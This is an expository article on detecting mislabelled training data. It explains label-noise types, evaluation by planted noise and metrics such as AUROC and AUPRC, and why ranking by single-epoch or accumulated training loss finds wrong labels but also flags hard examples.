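# Training loss and influence scores as detectors of mislabelled data

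## What is label noise, and how is a detector tested?

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". A large dataset may contain thousands of these errors. Checking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers have developed scores that rank examples from most to least suspect. A person then checks the highest-ranked examples, or a program deletes them. The score that takes the least computation is the training loss, the penalty a model receives on each example it learns from. Influence scores, which estimate how much each example changed the model, take more computation. Experiments comparing the two have produced conflicting results, though many researchers regard influence as the better detector of wrong labels.

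### Classifiers, loss and gradients

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses images of cats and dogs to explain supervised learning. An algorithm receives pairs, each made of an instance (an image) and a label ("cat" or "dog"), and has to find a rule that labels new images. Each pair is an example, and together the examples form the training set. When the labels are categories, the learned rule is called a classifier. Most modern classifiers give each class a probability.

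The usual training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. If the model gives probability $p$ to the label on record, the loss on that example is

$$\ell = -\ln p.$$

Suppose a photograph is labelled "cat". A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, while one that gives it 0.02 has a loss of 3.91, about 37 times as much. The formula uses the recorded label whether or not it is correct. A loss of 3.91 can therefore occur because the model recognises what the photograph shows but the label is wrong, or because the model fails to recognise a correctly labelled cat.

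A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which in a neural network often number in the millions. The gradient of the loss on an example gives, for each parameter, the rate at which that loss would change if the parameter moved slightly. Training repeatedly computes gradients on small batches of examples and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training. The same photograph may have a loss of 3.91 at an early checkpoint and 0.105 at a late one, so a score based on loss depends on which checkpoint is used.

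### Where wrong labels come from

Most wrong labels come from cheap labelling methods. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes three common sources. Crowd workers, who are paid by the task, differ in how carefully they follow the guidelines. Web scraping takes labels from a search engine, whose results do not always match the query. Automatic labelling rules turn an expert's knowledge into short programs. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that marks any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive, which would mislabel a review that says "anything but pleasant".

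These ways of labelling can produce high error rates. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with three workers labelling each image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote of the three was wrong 9.03% of the time. Deliberately choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three had given one raised the rate to 40.21%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer classes, one worker labelled each image, and 40.20% of the labels were wrong. Wei and colleagues also list estimates for two web-scraped sets, 20% for Food-101N and 38% for Clothing1M. Error rates in the 19 rule-labelled datasets that George and colleagues assembled range from 3% to 50%.

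Well-known benchmarks are cleaner than this, though they have errors too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten of them in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They first used an algorithm called confident learning to flag labels that differed from the predictions of models that had not trained on those labels. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each of a random sample of flagged examples in the two largest sets. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

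| Dataset | Content | Flags that workers confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 15 of 100 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 54 of 275 | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 82 of 93 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 275 of 307 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 458 of 2,360 | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 725 of 1,310 | 2.90% |
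| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 732 of 1,000 | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 2,916 of 5,440 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 585 of 2,235 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 1,870 of 2,500 | 10.12% |

The average is 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm did not flag. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, twice the earlier estimate. That figure depends on who does the relabelling. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the new labels with an older set called ReaL, and found that 11.1% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong according to the new labels and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two sets agree on whether an original label is right for only 86%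 of images.

### What counts as mislabelled

Some of that disagreement is human error, but some comes from ambiguity in the word "mislabelled". George and colleagues separate two cases. In the simpler one, every input $x$ has exactly one true class, $f(x)$, and an example with recorded label $\tilde{y}$ is mislabelled when $\tilde{y} \neq f(x)$. For example, a handwritten 8 with the label 9 is clearly mislabelled.

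In the other case the input does not settle the class. Two patients with identical test results may have different diseases, so the truth is a probability distribution over classes, $P(Y \mid X = x)$. George and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an input that belongs to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%, and an example that carries the rarer label. One input in a hundred of this kind really does belong to the rarer class, so the label may be perfectly accurate. It also looks exactly like a mistake. Their way out is a threshold $\tau$: an example counts as mislabelled when

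$$P(Y = \tilde{y} \mid X = x) < \tau.$$

The rarer label is an error if $\tau$ is 5% but not if it is 0.5%. If two classes are equally likely, neither label is an error under any threshold up to one half. The definition also covers the simple case, where the wrong classes all have probability zero. Its weakness is that it uses the true probability, which nobody knows and a model can only estimate. George and colleagues also warn that the definition suits people who want to get the majority class right, but may suit them badly when the rare cases are what matter, as in work on fairness.

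Another difficulty is that many photographs have no single correct label. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of ImageNet's validation images show objects from more than one class and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A single label on a picture of a desk with a mouse, a keyboard and a telephone is true but arbitrary. The same problem appears among the 2,916 ImageNet errors that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed. Most workers agreed on the algorithm's proposed replacement class in 1,428 of them. A majority saw both the old class and the proposed one in 597 and neither in 293, and no majority formed in the other 598. So the check produced no single corrected label for about half of the confirmed errors.

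### Three kinds of noise

Label errors also differ in which examples they affect, and this matters a great deal for detection. The standard way to describe them is a transition matrix, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ is labelled $j$.

Under uniform (or "symmetric") noise, every example has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being mislabelled, and the wrong label is drawn uniformly from the other classes. With $K$ classes, $T_{ii} = 1-\epsilon$ and every other entry of $T$ is $\epsilon/(K-1)$. For ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.4$, a truck keeps its label 60% of the time and gets each of the nine wrong labels about 4.4% of the time, so the correct label is still far more common than any single wrong one.

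Under class-dependent noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class. For example, crowd workers mistake trucks for automobiles far more often than for frogs. Wei and colleagues put the confusion between trucks and automobiles at roughly 25 to 30%. Class-dependent noise still treats all examples in a class alike, so every truck is equally likely to be mislabelled.

In instance-dependent noise, the flip probability depends on the input as well as the class, so the matrix becomes a function of the input, $T_{ij}(x)$, and a blurred truck can be more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. Diochnos gives the usual motivation, which is that instances near the boundary between two classes have very similar features, so a human expert is more likely to mislabel them. Theorists often assume Massart noise, where the flip probability in a two-class problem varies with the input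 but stays below a fixed bound that is less than one half, so the correct label is always the more likely one. Real labelling processes can exceed this bound. For example, the "pleasant" rule, used alone, would mislabel every negative review that contains the word. Wei and colleagues compared their workers' errors with class-dependent noise, by inspection and by statistical test, and concluded that the human errors depend on the instance.

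### The planted-noise test

Testing a detector requires knowing which labels are wrong, and nobody knows this for most real datasets. In the standard test, the experimenter therefore takes a dataset with trusted labels, flips some of them at random, records which ones, and trains a model on the corrupted data. The detector then ranks all the examples, and the experimenter counts how many flipped labels turn up within an inspection budget, which is the share of the training set that a person could realistically check.

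Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them with flipped labels, and the budget allows inspecting the top-ranked 10%. If those 1,000 examples include 700 of the flips, recall (the share of all wrong labels found) is 70%, and so is precision (the share of inspected labels that are wrong). Doubling the budget might bring the count to 850, which would raise recall to 85% and lower precision to 42.5%. A random ordering would find about 100 flips at the first budget and 200 at the second. At a 5% budget, no detector can exceed 50% recall, because only 500 examples are inspected and 1,000 are mislabelled. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the budget and the noise rate.

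The stated noise rate can be higher than the share of labels that are wrong. George and colleagues add uniform noise by giving each example, with probability 30%, a new label drawn from all the classes, including the true one. In a two-class dataset, half of those new labels are correct, so "30% noise" leaves 15% of the labels wrong.

Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, report lift, which is precision divided by the overall error rate. The maximum possible lift is therefore higher when fewer labels are wrong. One of their scores reached a lift of 2.49 in the top 100 on one version of CIFAR-10 and 11.10 on another. Practically all of the top 100 labels were wrong in both cases, and the lifts differed because the overall error rates were about 40% and 9%.

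Other measures summarise the whole ranking without fixing a budget. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the share of wrong labels, which makes it easy to compare across datasets but also easy to overinterpret. For example, if a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on 10,000 examples, of which 100 are mislabelled, then on average 5% of the 9,900 correct examples, or 495, rank above any given mislabelled one. A reviewer working down that list may well see far more correct labels than wrong ones.

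The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking has an expected AUPRC equal to the share of labels that are wrong, whereas its expected AUROC is 0.5. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, presents a simulation with few positive cases in which a classifier has an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision (a standard estimate of AUPRC) of only 0.32. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued on similar grounds, in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, that precision and recall are the better guide when positives are rare.

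McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. They prove that correcting any misranked pair of neighbouring examples raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the pair is near the top of the ranking. They conclude that the choice between the two should depend on which mistakes matter most, not on rarity. Mistakes at the top matter most to a reviewer who will only see the top few per cent of a ranking, so AUPRC or recall at a stated budget seems the better fit.

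The planted-noise test has two known weaknesses. First, it treats every label that the experimenter did not flip as correct, so a detector that finds an error already in the dataset is marked wrong. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where well under 1% of test-set labels are wrong, but it would matter on a dataset as noisy as ImageNet's validation set. Second, the flips are usually uniform, and such errors tend to be easier to find than human ones, so the test can overstate how well a detector works. The alternative is to use data with both unverified and verified labels, such as Wei and colleagues' relabelled CIFAR images or the rule-labelled sets of George and colleagues.

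### Finding errors and training better models

All these measures apply to the detector's ranking. Many researchers instead delete or relabel the most suspect examples, train a new model on the resulting data, and report how well it does on clean test data. Chibane and colleagues judge detectors by deleting the suspect examples. George and colleagues do the same, and in a second experiment they correct the 10% of labels ranked most suspect.

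False alarms matter differently for the two goals. Deleting a correctly labelled example does no harm if plenty like it remain, so a detector can raise many false alarms among ordinary cat photographs and still yield a good classifier. Deleting the only photographs of a rare breed can seriously harm the classifier, even though each deletion counts as just one false alarm in the AUROC. When a human reviews the flagged examples instead, a false alarm takes a few seconds to check and the photograph stays in. Kuan and Mueller add that a corrected dataset is useful in its own right. Later models can be trained on it, and no model's accuracy can be measured properly without correct test labels. Across their detectors and datasets, George and colleagues found only a mild correlation between AUROC and the quality of the model trained on the filtered data, so readers cannot infer much about one from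 a paper that reports only the other.

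## Why does ranking examples by training loss find wrong labels?

Ranking by loss works only if wrong labels have higher losses than correct ones at the time of measurement. This difference has often disappeared by the end of training, because a large network that trains for long enough fits nearly every label, right or wrong, and nearly all losses end up close to zero. Loss is still useful earlier in training because the network first learns patterns that many examples share, and only later learns individual exceptions, which include most wrong labels.

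### Patterns first, exceptions later

By 2017 researchers knew that deep networks can memorise random labels, meaning that they fit each label individually when the rest of the data would not predict it. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks learn real data the same way. They trained a small network 100 times from different starting points, each time for one epoch (one pass through the training data). On real data, the network classified many images correctly in almost every run and many others wrongly in almost every run, so some images were clearly easier than others. These differences were much smaller on random data. They also randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted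 the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation with little harm to learning on real data.

That evidence was indirect, since held-out accuracy doesn't measure what the network predicts for the mislabelled images. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) examined those predictions directly in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They flipped 40% of CIFAR-10's labels and trained a standard image network, ResNet-34. Early in training, it predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but by the end it predicted the wrong labels it had been given.

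*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures the two phases in simple fully connected networks. At epoch 5, the network predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples when the noise rate was 20%, and for 83% when it was 80%. It had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. After 200 epochs, the network had memorised between 96% and 98% of the wrong labels. When a network gives another class a higher probability than the recorded label, that label has a probability below one half and therefore a loss above 0.69. Nearly all the wrong labels therefore had a substantial loss at epoch 5, but few did by epoch 200.

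Liu and colleagues also proved that early learning followed by memorisation occurs in a linear classifier, so it does not depend on having a deep network. The explanation lies in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For class $c$, example $i$ contributes

$$x_i\,(p_{ic} - y_{ic}),$$

where $x_i$ is the example's features, $p_{ic}$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$, and $y_{ic}$ is 1 if the recorded label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. Each example therefore pulls the model towards its own label, with a strength equal to the gap between the prediction and the label.

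Suppose there are 100 photographs of cats, 80 labelled "cat" and 20 labelled "dog", and an untrained model gives each class a probability of 0.5. During training, each photograph pulls the model towards its label, at first with strength 0.5. On the features that all cats share, the correct labels have a total pull of 40 towards "cat" and the wrong ones a total pull of 10 towards "dog", so the model learns to predict "cat". As it does, the correct labels pull less and the wrong ones pull more. When the probability of "cat" reaches 0.8, both totals are 16, and the shared features can't lower the total loss any further. A correct label now has a loss of 0.22 and a wrong one a loss of 1.61. The model can still use features found in only one photograph, such as the pattern on a cushion, because no other photograph pulls against them. It uses them to fit the 20 wrong labels individually, and their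 losses fall towards zero.

The theorem covers two clusters of points with limited spread and almost as many features as examples. Later papers extend the result to other models. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives the same two stages for a two-layer convolutional network, and proves that stopping training at the end of the first stage gives a low test error. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) analyses LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a large model by training only a small low-rank addition to its weights. According to its theorem, the model learns clean patterns before a threshold time, and most of the memorisation happens after it. A lower rank lengthens the clean phase.

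Networks can also fit wrong labels before correct ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found this in the first epochs of training on arithmetic tasks, and also with a three-layer network on MNIST. Both experiments used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set, and the paper argues that a wrong label can then receive a larger gradient signal than a correct one. Ranking examples from highest to lowest loss in those epochs would tend to put correct labels at the top. The reversal may be rare in practice, because most image classifiers train on small batches, but whether a network learns general patterns before wrong labels seems to depend on the task and the training method.

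### Which kinds of noise the theory allows

The small-loss criterion treats examples with low loss as correctly labelled and those with high loss as suspect. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes it as widely adopted. It was already common when Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) worked out when it should succeed, in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*. They assume that each input has one true class and that the noise is class-dependent, so an example of class $i$ is labelled $j$ with probability $T_{ij}$.

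They begin with an ideal network, one that minimises the expected loss over the whole noisy distribution, not just a finite training set. For an input of true class $i$, this network gives each label $k$ the probability $T_{ik}$, because cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the labels' actual frequencies. The model in the cat example did this when it gave "cat" a probability of 0.8. A correctly labelled example of class $k$ therefore has a loss of $-\ln T_{kk}$, and an example of class $j$ wrongly labelled $k$ has a loss of $-\ln T_{jk}$. The correctly labelled example has the lower loss whenever $T_{kk} > T_{jk}$.

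Their theorem accordingly requires, for every class $i$,

$$T_{ii} > \max\Big\{\max_{j\neq i} T_{ij},\ \max_{j\neq i} T_{ji}\Big\}.$$

The first part means that the true label remains the most common label within each class. Gui and colleagues show that the ideal network predicts the true class for every input exactly when this part holds. The second part means that examples of class $i$ are labelled $i$ at a higher rate than examples of any other class. Under this condition, a correctly labelled example has a lower loss than a mislabelled example with the same recorded label.

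Descriptions of the condition often mention only the first part, which is not enough. Suppose labellers identify 40% of lynxes correctly and divide the rest equally among "jaguar", "leopard" and "cheetah". They identify 55% of jaguars correctly and call the other 45% "lynx". The true label is the most common one in both classes, yet the ideal network has a higher loss on a correctly labelled lynx (0.92) than on a jaguar labelled "lynx" (0.80).

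Now suppose the labellers call those 45% of jaguars "leopard" instead, and label every leopard and cheetah correctly. The full condition then holds. Among examples labelled "leopard", the real leopards have a loss of 0 and the jaguars a loss of 0.80, as the theorem implies. But a correctly labelled lynx still has a loss of 0.92, so ranking the whole dataset together would put the lynx above the mislabelled jaguars. This is why Gui and colleagues compare only examples with the same recorded label.

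No real network is ideal, so a second theorem allows for error. The ordering survives if every predicted probability lies within

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(T_{kk} - T_{jk})$$

of the ideal one. With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the tolerance is about 0.28. If all the errors in a class go to one other class, also at a rate of 40%, it is only 0.10, although the share of wrong labels is the same. This suggests that concentrated errors should be harder to find than scattered ones.

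Experiments by Gui and colleagues on CIFAR-10 agree with the theory. When they raised the noise beyond what the theory's condition allows, by relabelling 50% or 60% of a class as one other class, some wrongly labelled examples had lower losses than correctly labelled ones. They also trained networks on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the noisy data, expecting more data to bring the network closer to the ideal. As the amount of data grew, so did the gap between the mean losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples, and the selection became more precise.

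The theory leaves out memorisation and hard examples, which both matter in practice. Its ideal network never memorises, so the theorem fits a real network best after it has learned the patterns and before it has fitted the exceptions. The theory also assumes that the noise depends only on the class, so the ideal network has the same loss on every correctly labelled lynx, however blurred or unusual the picture.

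### From losses to decisions

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters when the loss is measured. Suppose a ten-class network trains for five epochs on two images, one hard to classify but correctly labelled and the other mislabelled.

| Loss after epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, correct label | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Wrong label | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.73 |

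An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so its loss is about 2.3. On a mislabelled example, the loss first rises above this level because the network is becoming confident in the true class. It falls when the network begins to memorise the wrong label.

The simplest method ranks examples by their loss at a single epoch. At epoch 3 the losses differ by 1.8 and the wrong label is easy to pick out, but at epoch 5 they are equal and the ranking can't separate the two examples. Nobody knows in advance which epoch is best, and with real data it differs from example to example. The loss at a single epoch is also noisy. Gui and colleagues plotted the losses of a correctly labelled and a mislabelled example and found large fluctuations from one epoch to the next.

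One way to find wrong labels is to flag every example whose loss exceeds a fixed cut-off. A cut-off of 1.0 flags both images at epochs 1 and 2, only the mislabelled one at epoch 3, and neither after that. *Step-E* (2025) states the assumption behind a cut-off, that some value lies above the loss of every correct example and below that of every corrupted one, and calls it idealised. George and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to trust an example only if its loss stays below the cut-off for several epochs in a row. Many other methods instead rank the examples by loss and keep a fixed share from the low end, which requires an estimate of the noise rate.

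A two-component mixture estimates the boundary from the losses themselves. It treats their histogram as the sum of two overlapping humps, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones. A fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It estimates how likely each example is to belong to each hump, then recalculates the position, width and size of the humps from those estimates. Each example ends up with a probability of being mislabelled:

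$$P(\text{wrong}\mid \ell) = \frac{\pi f_1(\ell)}{\pi f_1(\ell) + (1-\pi) f_0(\ell)},$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the densities of the high-loss and low-loss humps and $\pi$ is the estimated share of wrong labels. Suppose the humps are normal curves, the low one with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.3 and the high one with mean 2.4 and standard deviation 0.6, and that 20% of labels are wrong. A loss of 1.2 then gives a 37% probability of a wrong label, and a loss of 1.5 gives 97%. DivideMix, a well-known training method, uses such a mixture to choose which labels to trust and treats the remaining images as unlabelled, as Liu and colleagues explain. The fit adapts to the scale of the losses at each epoch, but it can't separate humps that lie on top of each other. In *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026), where a small classifier learned from the fixed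 features of a large pretrained network, the loss distributions of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%.

Co-teaching, which dates from 2018, acts on the losses during training, in order to keep wrong labels from being memorised at all. It trains two networks at once. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, follow the same procedure with a more elaborate score. For each small batch:

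1. Each network computes its loss on every example in the batch.
2. Each network selects the share $R$ of the batch with the lowest losses.
3. Each network updates its parameters on the examples that the other one selected.

The networks exchange their selections because a network that selected its own training data would reinforce its own mistakes. The share $R$ starts near 100% and shrinks over the first epochs to one minus the assumed noise rate. With 40% noise and a ten-epoch schedule, each network keeps 96% of a batch in epoch 1, 80% in epoch 5 and 60% from epoch 10 onwards. Wrong labels do little damage in the early epochs, when the network is still learning shared patterns, so the procedure can keep them until memorisation becomes a danger. JoCoR, a later variant, selects examples by a joint loss that also includes a penalty for disagreement between the two networks.

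Liu and colleagues point out that this kind of selection slows learning, because the chosen examples are the ones the networks already predict well and so have small gradients. Co-teaching also does not directly give a list of suspect labels, since it makes a new selection in each batch and produces no single ranking.

### Averaging over training

Averaging the loss over epochs removes the need to find the right epoch at which to compare examples. In the five-epoch example, the averages are 0.81 and 1.73, although the final losses are equal. After 20 more epochs at a loss of 0.05, the averages shrink to 0.20 and 0.39, but their order is unchanged because the summed losses still differ by 4.6. Averaging also smooths out chance fluctuations. In an experiment by Xia and colleagues, on a version of MNIST with noisy labels and unequal class sizes, a correctly labelled example had a higher loss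 than a mislabelled one in the first two epochs but a lower loss on average.

The method that Gui and colleagues derive from their theory trains a network on all the noisy data and computes every example's loss after each epoch. When training ends, it averages each example's losses, groups the examples by recorded label, and ranks each group by average loss. It then keeps the lowest-loss examples in each group and trains a new network on them. The share it keeps is slightly less than the estimated share of correct labels. With a noise rate of 40% in a class, for example, the default setting would keep 52% of that class. A further adjustment stops the selection from drifting too far from the true balance of classes.

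Gui and colleagues had each method select the same proportion of the data and compared the precision of what they selected, meaning the share of selected examples whose labels are correct.

| Method | CIFAR-10, uniform 50% | CIFAR-10, pairwise 40% | CIFAR-10, structured 40% | CIFAR-100, uniform 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 92.3% | 81.4% | 90.6% | 33.4% |
| JoCoR | 93.1% | 82.7% | 91.7% | 40.8% |
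| Mean loss, one ranking | 94.6% | 84.6% | 92.0% | 65.1% |
| Mean loss, class by class | 94.7% | 84.7% | 95.0% | 66.1% |

Pairwise noise changes labels from each class to the next in a fixed order, and structured noise changes them between similar classes, such as from truck to automobile. Precision is about ten percentage points lower under 40% pairwise noise than under 50% uniform noise, which fits the prediction that concentrated errors are harder to find. Averaging gives its largest gain on CIFAR-100, where only about a fifth of the labels are correct. Ranking examples within each class makes little difference except under structured noise, where some classes have many errors and others none.

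The benefit of ranking within classes did not carry over to the text and tabular datasets of George and colleagues. They filtered each dataset with and without ranking within classes, trained a classifier on the remaining examples each time, and found no consistent difference in test loss. They measured the classifier's performance, not the precision of the selection, so both results can be right. The case for ranking within classes is stronger when classes differ greatly in size. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), correct examples from two small classes of skin image had higher losses than most of the mislabelled examples in the dataset.

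A few extreme losses can dominate a plain average. Xia and colleagues propose two corrections. One replaces each loss $\ell$ with $\ln(1+\ell+\ell^2/2)$, which leaves small losses almost unchanged and shrinks a loss of 10 to about 4.1. The other discards outlying losses before averaging. They also lower the score of examples that the networks have rarely selected, so that a correctly labelled example with a high early loss has another chance to be selected.

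Area under the margin, or AUM, accumulates a different quantity. The margin is the network's raw score for the recorded label minus its highest raw score for any other class. It is negative when the network prefers another class, and AUM adds up the margins over training, so a low total marks a suspect label. With two classes, the loss follows directly from the margin $m$:

$$\ell = \ln(1 + e^{-m}).$$

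A margin of −4 gives a loss of 4.02, a margin of 4 gives 0.018, and a margin of 8 gives 0.0003. While the network strongly favours a different label, the loss falls almost as much as the margin rises. Once the network has fitted the given label, the margin can keep growing while the loss barely changes, so later epochs add almost nothing to the accumulated loss but can still add a lot to the AUM.

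The AUM method includes a way to choose a cut-off. The experimenter invents an extra class and assigns it to a random subset of the training examples, which are then certain to be mislabelled. The AUM values of these examples show how wrong labels score on this dataset with this network, and the experimenter can use them to set the cut-off. George and colleagues note that the method assumes real errors behave like these planted ones. That assumption is doubtful for human errors, because people tend to confuse similar classes.

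### Accumulated loss as a measure of memorisation

Recent work connects these averages to a formal definition of memorisation. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a network predicts the example's recorded label when the example is in the training set, minus that probability when it is left out. If networks predict a wrong label 99% of the time after training on it and 2% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.97. An ordinary cat photograph might score 0.01, because a network can learn to label it correctly from the other cat photographs. Estimating the scores for a whole dataset has required training between 2,000 and 10,000 networks.

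Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, propose a substitute that takes little compute, called Cumulative Sample Loss (CSL), which is an example's loss summed over all of training. Dividing this sum by the number of epochs gives the mean loss that Gui and colleagues had used four years earlier, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) defines CSL as that mean. CSL needs only one training run. Recording the losses that training already computes requires no further computation, while recomputing them all at the end of each epoch, as Gui and colleagues did, adds about a third to the compute used for training.

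Ravikumar and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about training, the average CSL of a group of examples sets an upper limit on the group's average memorisation score, up to a constant. A group with a low CSL therefore can't be heavily memorised. A detector assumes that examples with a high CSL are memorised, which the bound does not prove. The evidence for that assumption is empirical. On CIFAR-100, the correlation with published memorisation scores was 0.79 for CSL and 0.17 for the loss at the final epoch, and on ImageNet it was 0.64 and 0.50. A cruder record of training can also work well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that the number of epochs in which the network predicts the recorded label has a rank correlation of 0.85 with C-scores. C-scores measure how reliably networks classify an example they have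 not trained on.

Ravikumar and colleagues then tested CSL as a detector of wrong labels. They added uniform label noise to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, and measured AUROC.

| Score | CIFAR-10, 1% noise | CIFAR-10, 10% noise | CIFAR-100, 1% noise | CIFAR-100, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSL | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Input loss curvature | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.989 |
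| Second-split forgetting | 0.963 | 0.936 | 0.892 | 0.866 |
| Confident learning | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
| One minus the label's probability | 0.878 | 0.653 | 0.726 | 0.688 |
| First epoch with a correct prediction | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.526 | 0.520 |

Input loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the image changes slightly, averaged over training. It detects wrong labels nearly as well as CSL but takes up to 14 times as much computation. Second-split forgetting trains a network on half the data, continues on the other half, and records how soon the network stops predicting each label from the first half.

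The fifth row is the most informative comparison. Its score, one minus the label's probability, ranks examples in the same order as a single reading of the loss. Ravikumar and colleagues give no epoch for it, so they presumably took it at the end of training. On CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, the same kind of signal has an AUROC of 0.653 when read once and 0.987 when accumulated. A paper that tests "loss" as a baseline may mean either version, so its result is hard to interpret without knowing which. The score in the last row does no better than chance. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute this to noise in training, since a network can predict a label correctly in one epoch and incorrectly in the next.

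These figures are very high, but the planted errors were uniform, which is the easiest kind of noise to detect. The comparison included neither influence functions nor TracIn, so it doesn't show whether loss or influence is the better detector. On CIFAR-10 with 1% noise, an AUROC of 0.985 still means that roughly 750 correctly labelled images rank above the average mislabelled one.

CSL also found problems in the unmodified CIFAR-100, where the 32 highest-scoring images included duplicates with conflicting labels, such as one picture labelled both "crab" and "spider". A follow-up by Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, accumulates gradients instead of losses and again finds that networks learn heavily memorised examples late. These examples include rare or unusual images with correct labels, which a network also has to fit one at a time.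 A score that accurately approximates memorisation will therefore rank them as suspect too.

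## When does loss confuse hard examples with wrong ones?

The loss on an example stays high as long as the rest of the training data does not support its recorded label. This happens with most wrong labels, but also with a correct label on a photograph unlike any other in the dataset. Ranking by loss therefore wrongly flags hard examples, the correctly labelled ones that a model learns late or poorly. It also misses wrong labels that fit a pattern in the data, because a model learns those as easily as correct ones.

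### Correct labels with high loss

An example can be hard for several reasons. It may belong to a rare class, or be an unusual member of a common class, such as a hairless cat. It may lie near the boundary between two classes, like a lynx kitten that resembles a house cat. Or the input may be ambiguous, as when two patients with different diseases have identical test results.

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) formally distinguishes atypical examples from mislabelled ones. Mislabelling changes $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation between inputs and labels, but not $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs. An atypical example comes from a sparse region of $P(X)$, but its label follows the usual $P(Y \mid X)$. The paper also separates atypical examples from outliers, which come from outside the distribution, such as a picture of a dog among handwritten digits. An outlier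 is probably a fault in the dataset, whereas an atypical example is valid and a practitioner may even want to collect more like it. The loss doesn't reflect these distinctions, since it depends only on the probability that the model gives to the recorded label.

Rare examples have high losses because few others share their features. *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training* (2019) argues that easy examples dominate the first updates because training picks examples at random and most examples show the common patterns.

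More data would not lower the loss on ambiguous inputs. If 30% of patients with certain test results have disease A, even a perfect model gives that diagnosis a probability of 0.3, so its loss on each patient who has the disease is 1.20. In an unambiguous dataset where 40% of trucks are labelled "automobile", an ideal network gives that label a probability of 0.4, so its loss on a mislabelled truck is only 0.92. If both kinds of example were in one dataset, ranking by loss would mark the correct diagnosis as more suspect than the wrong label.

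### What the data alone cannot settle

George and colleagues sort these situations by how many training examples lie near an input and whether their labels agree.

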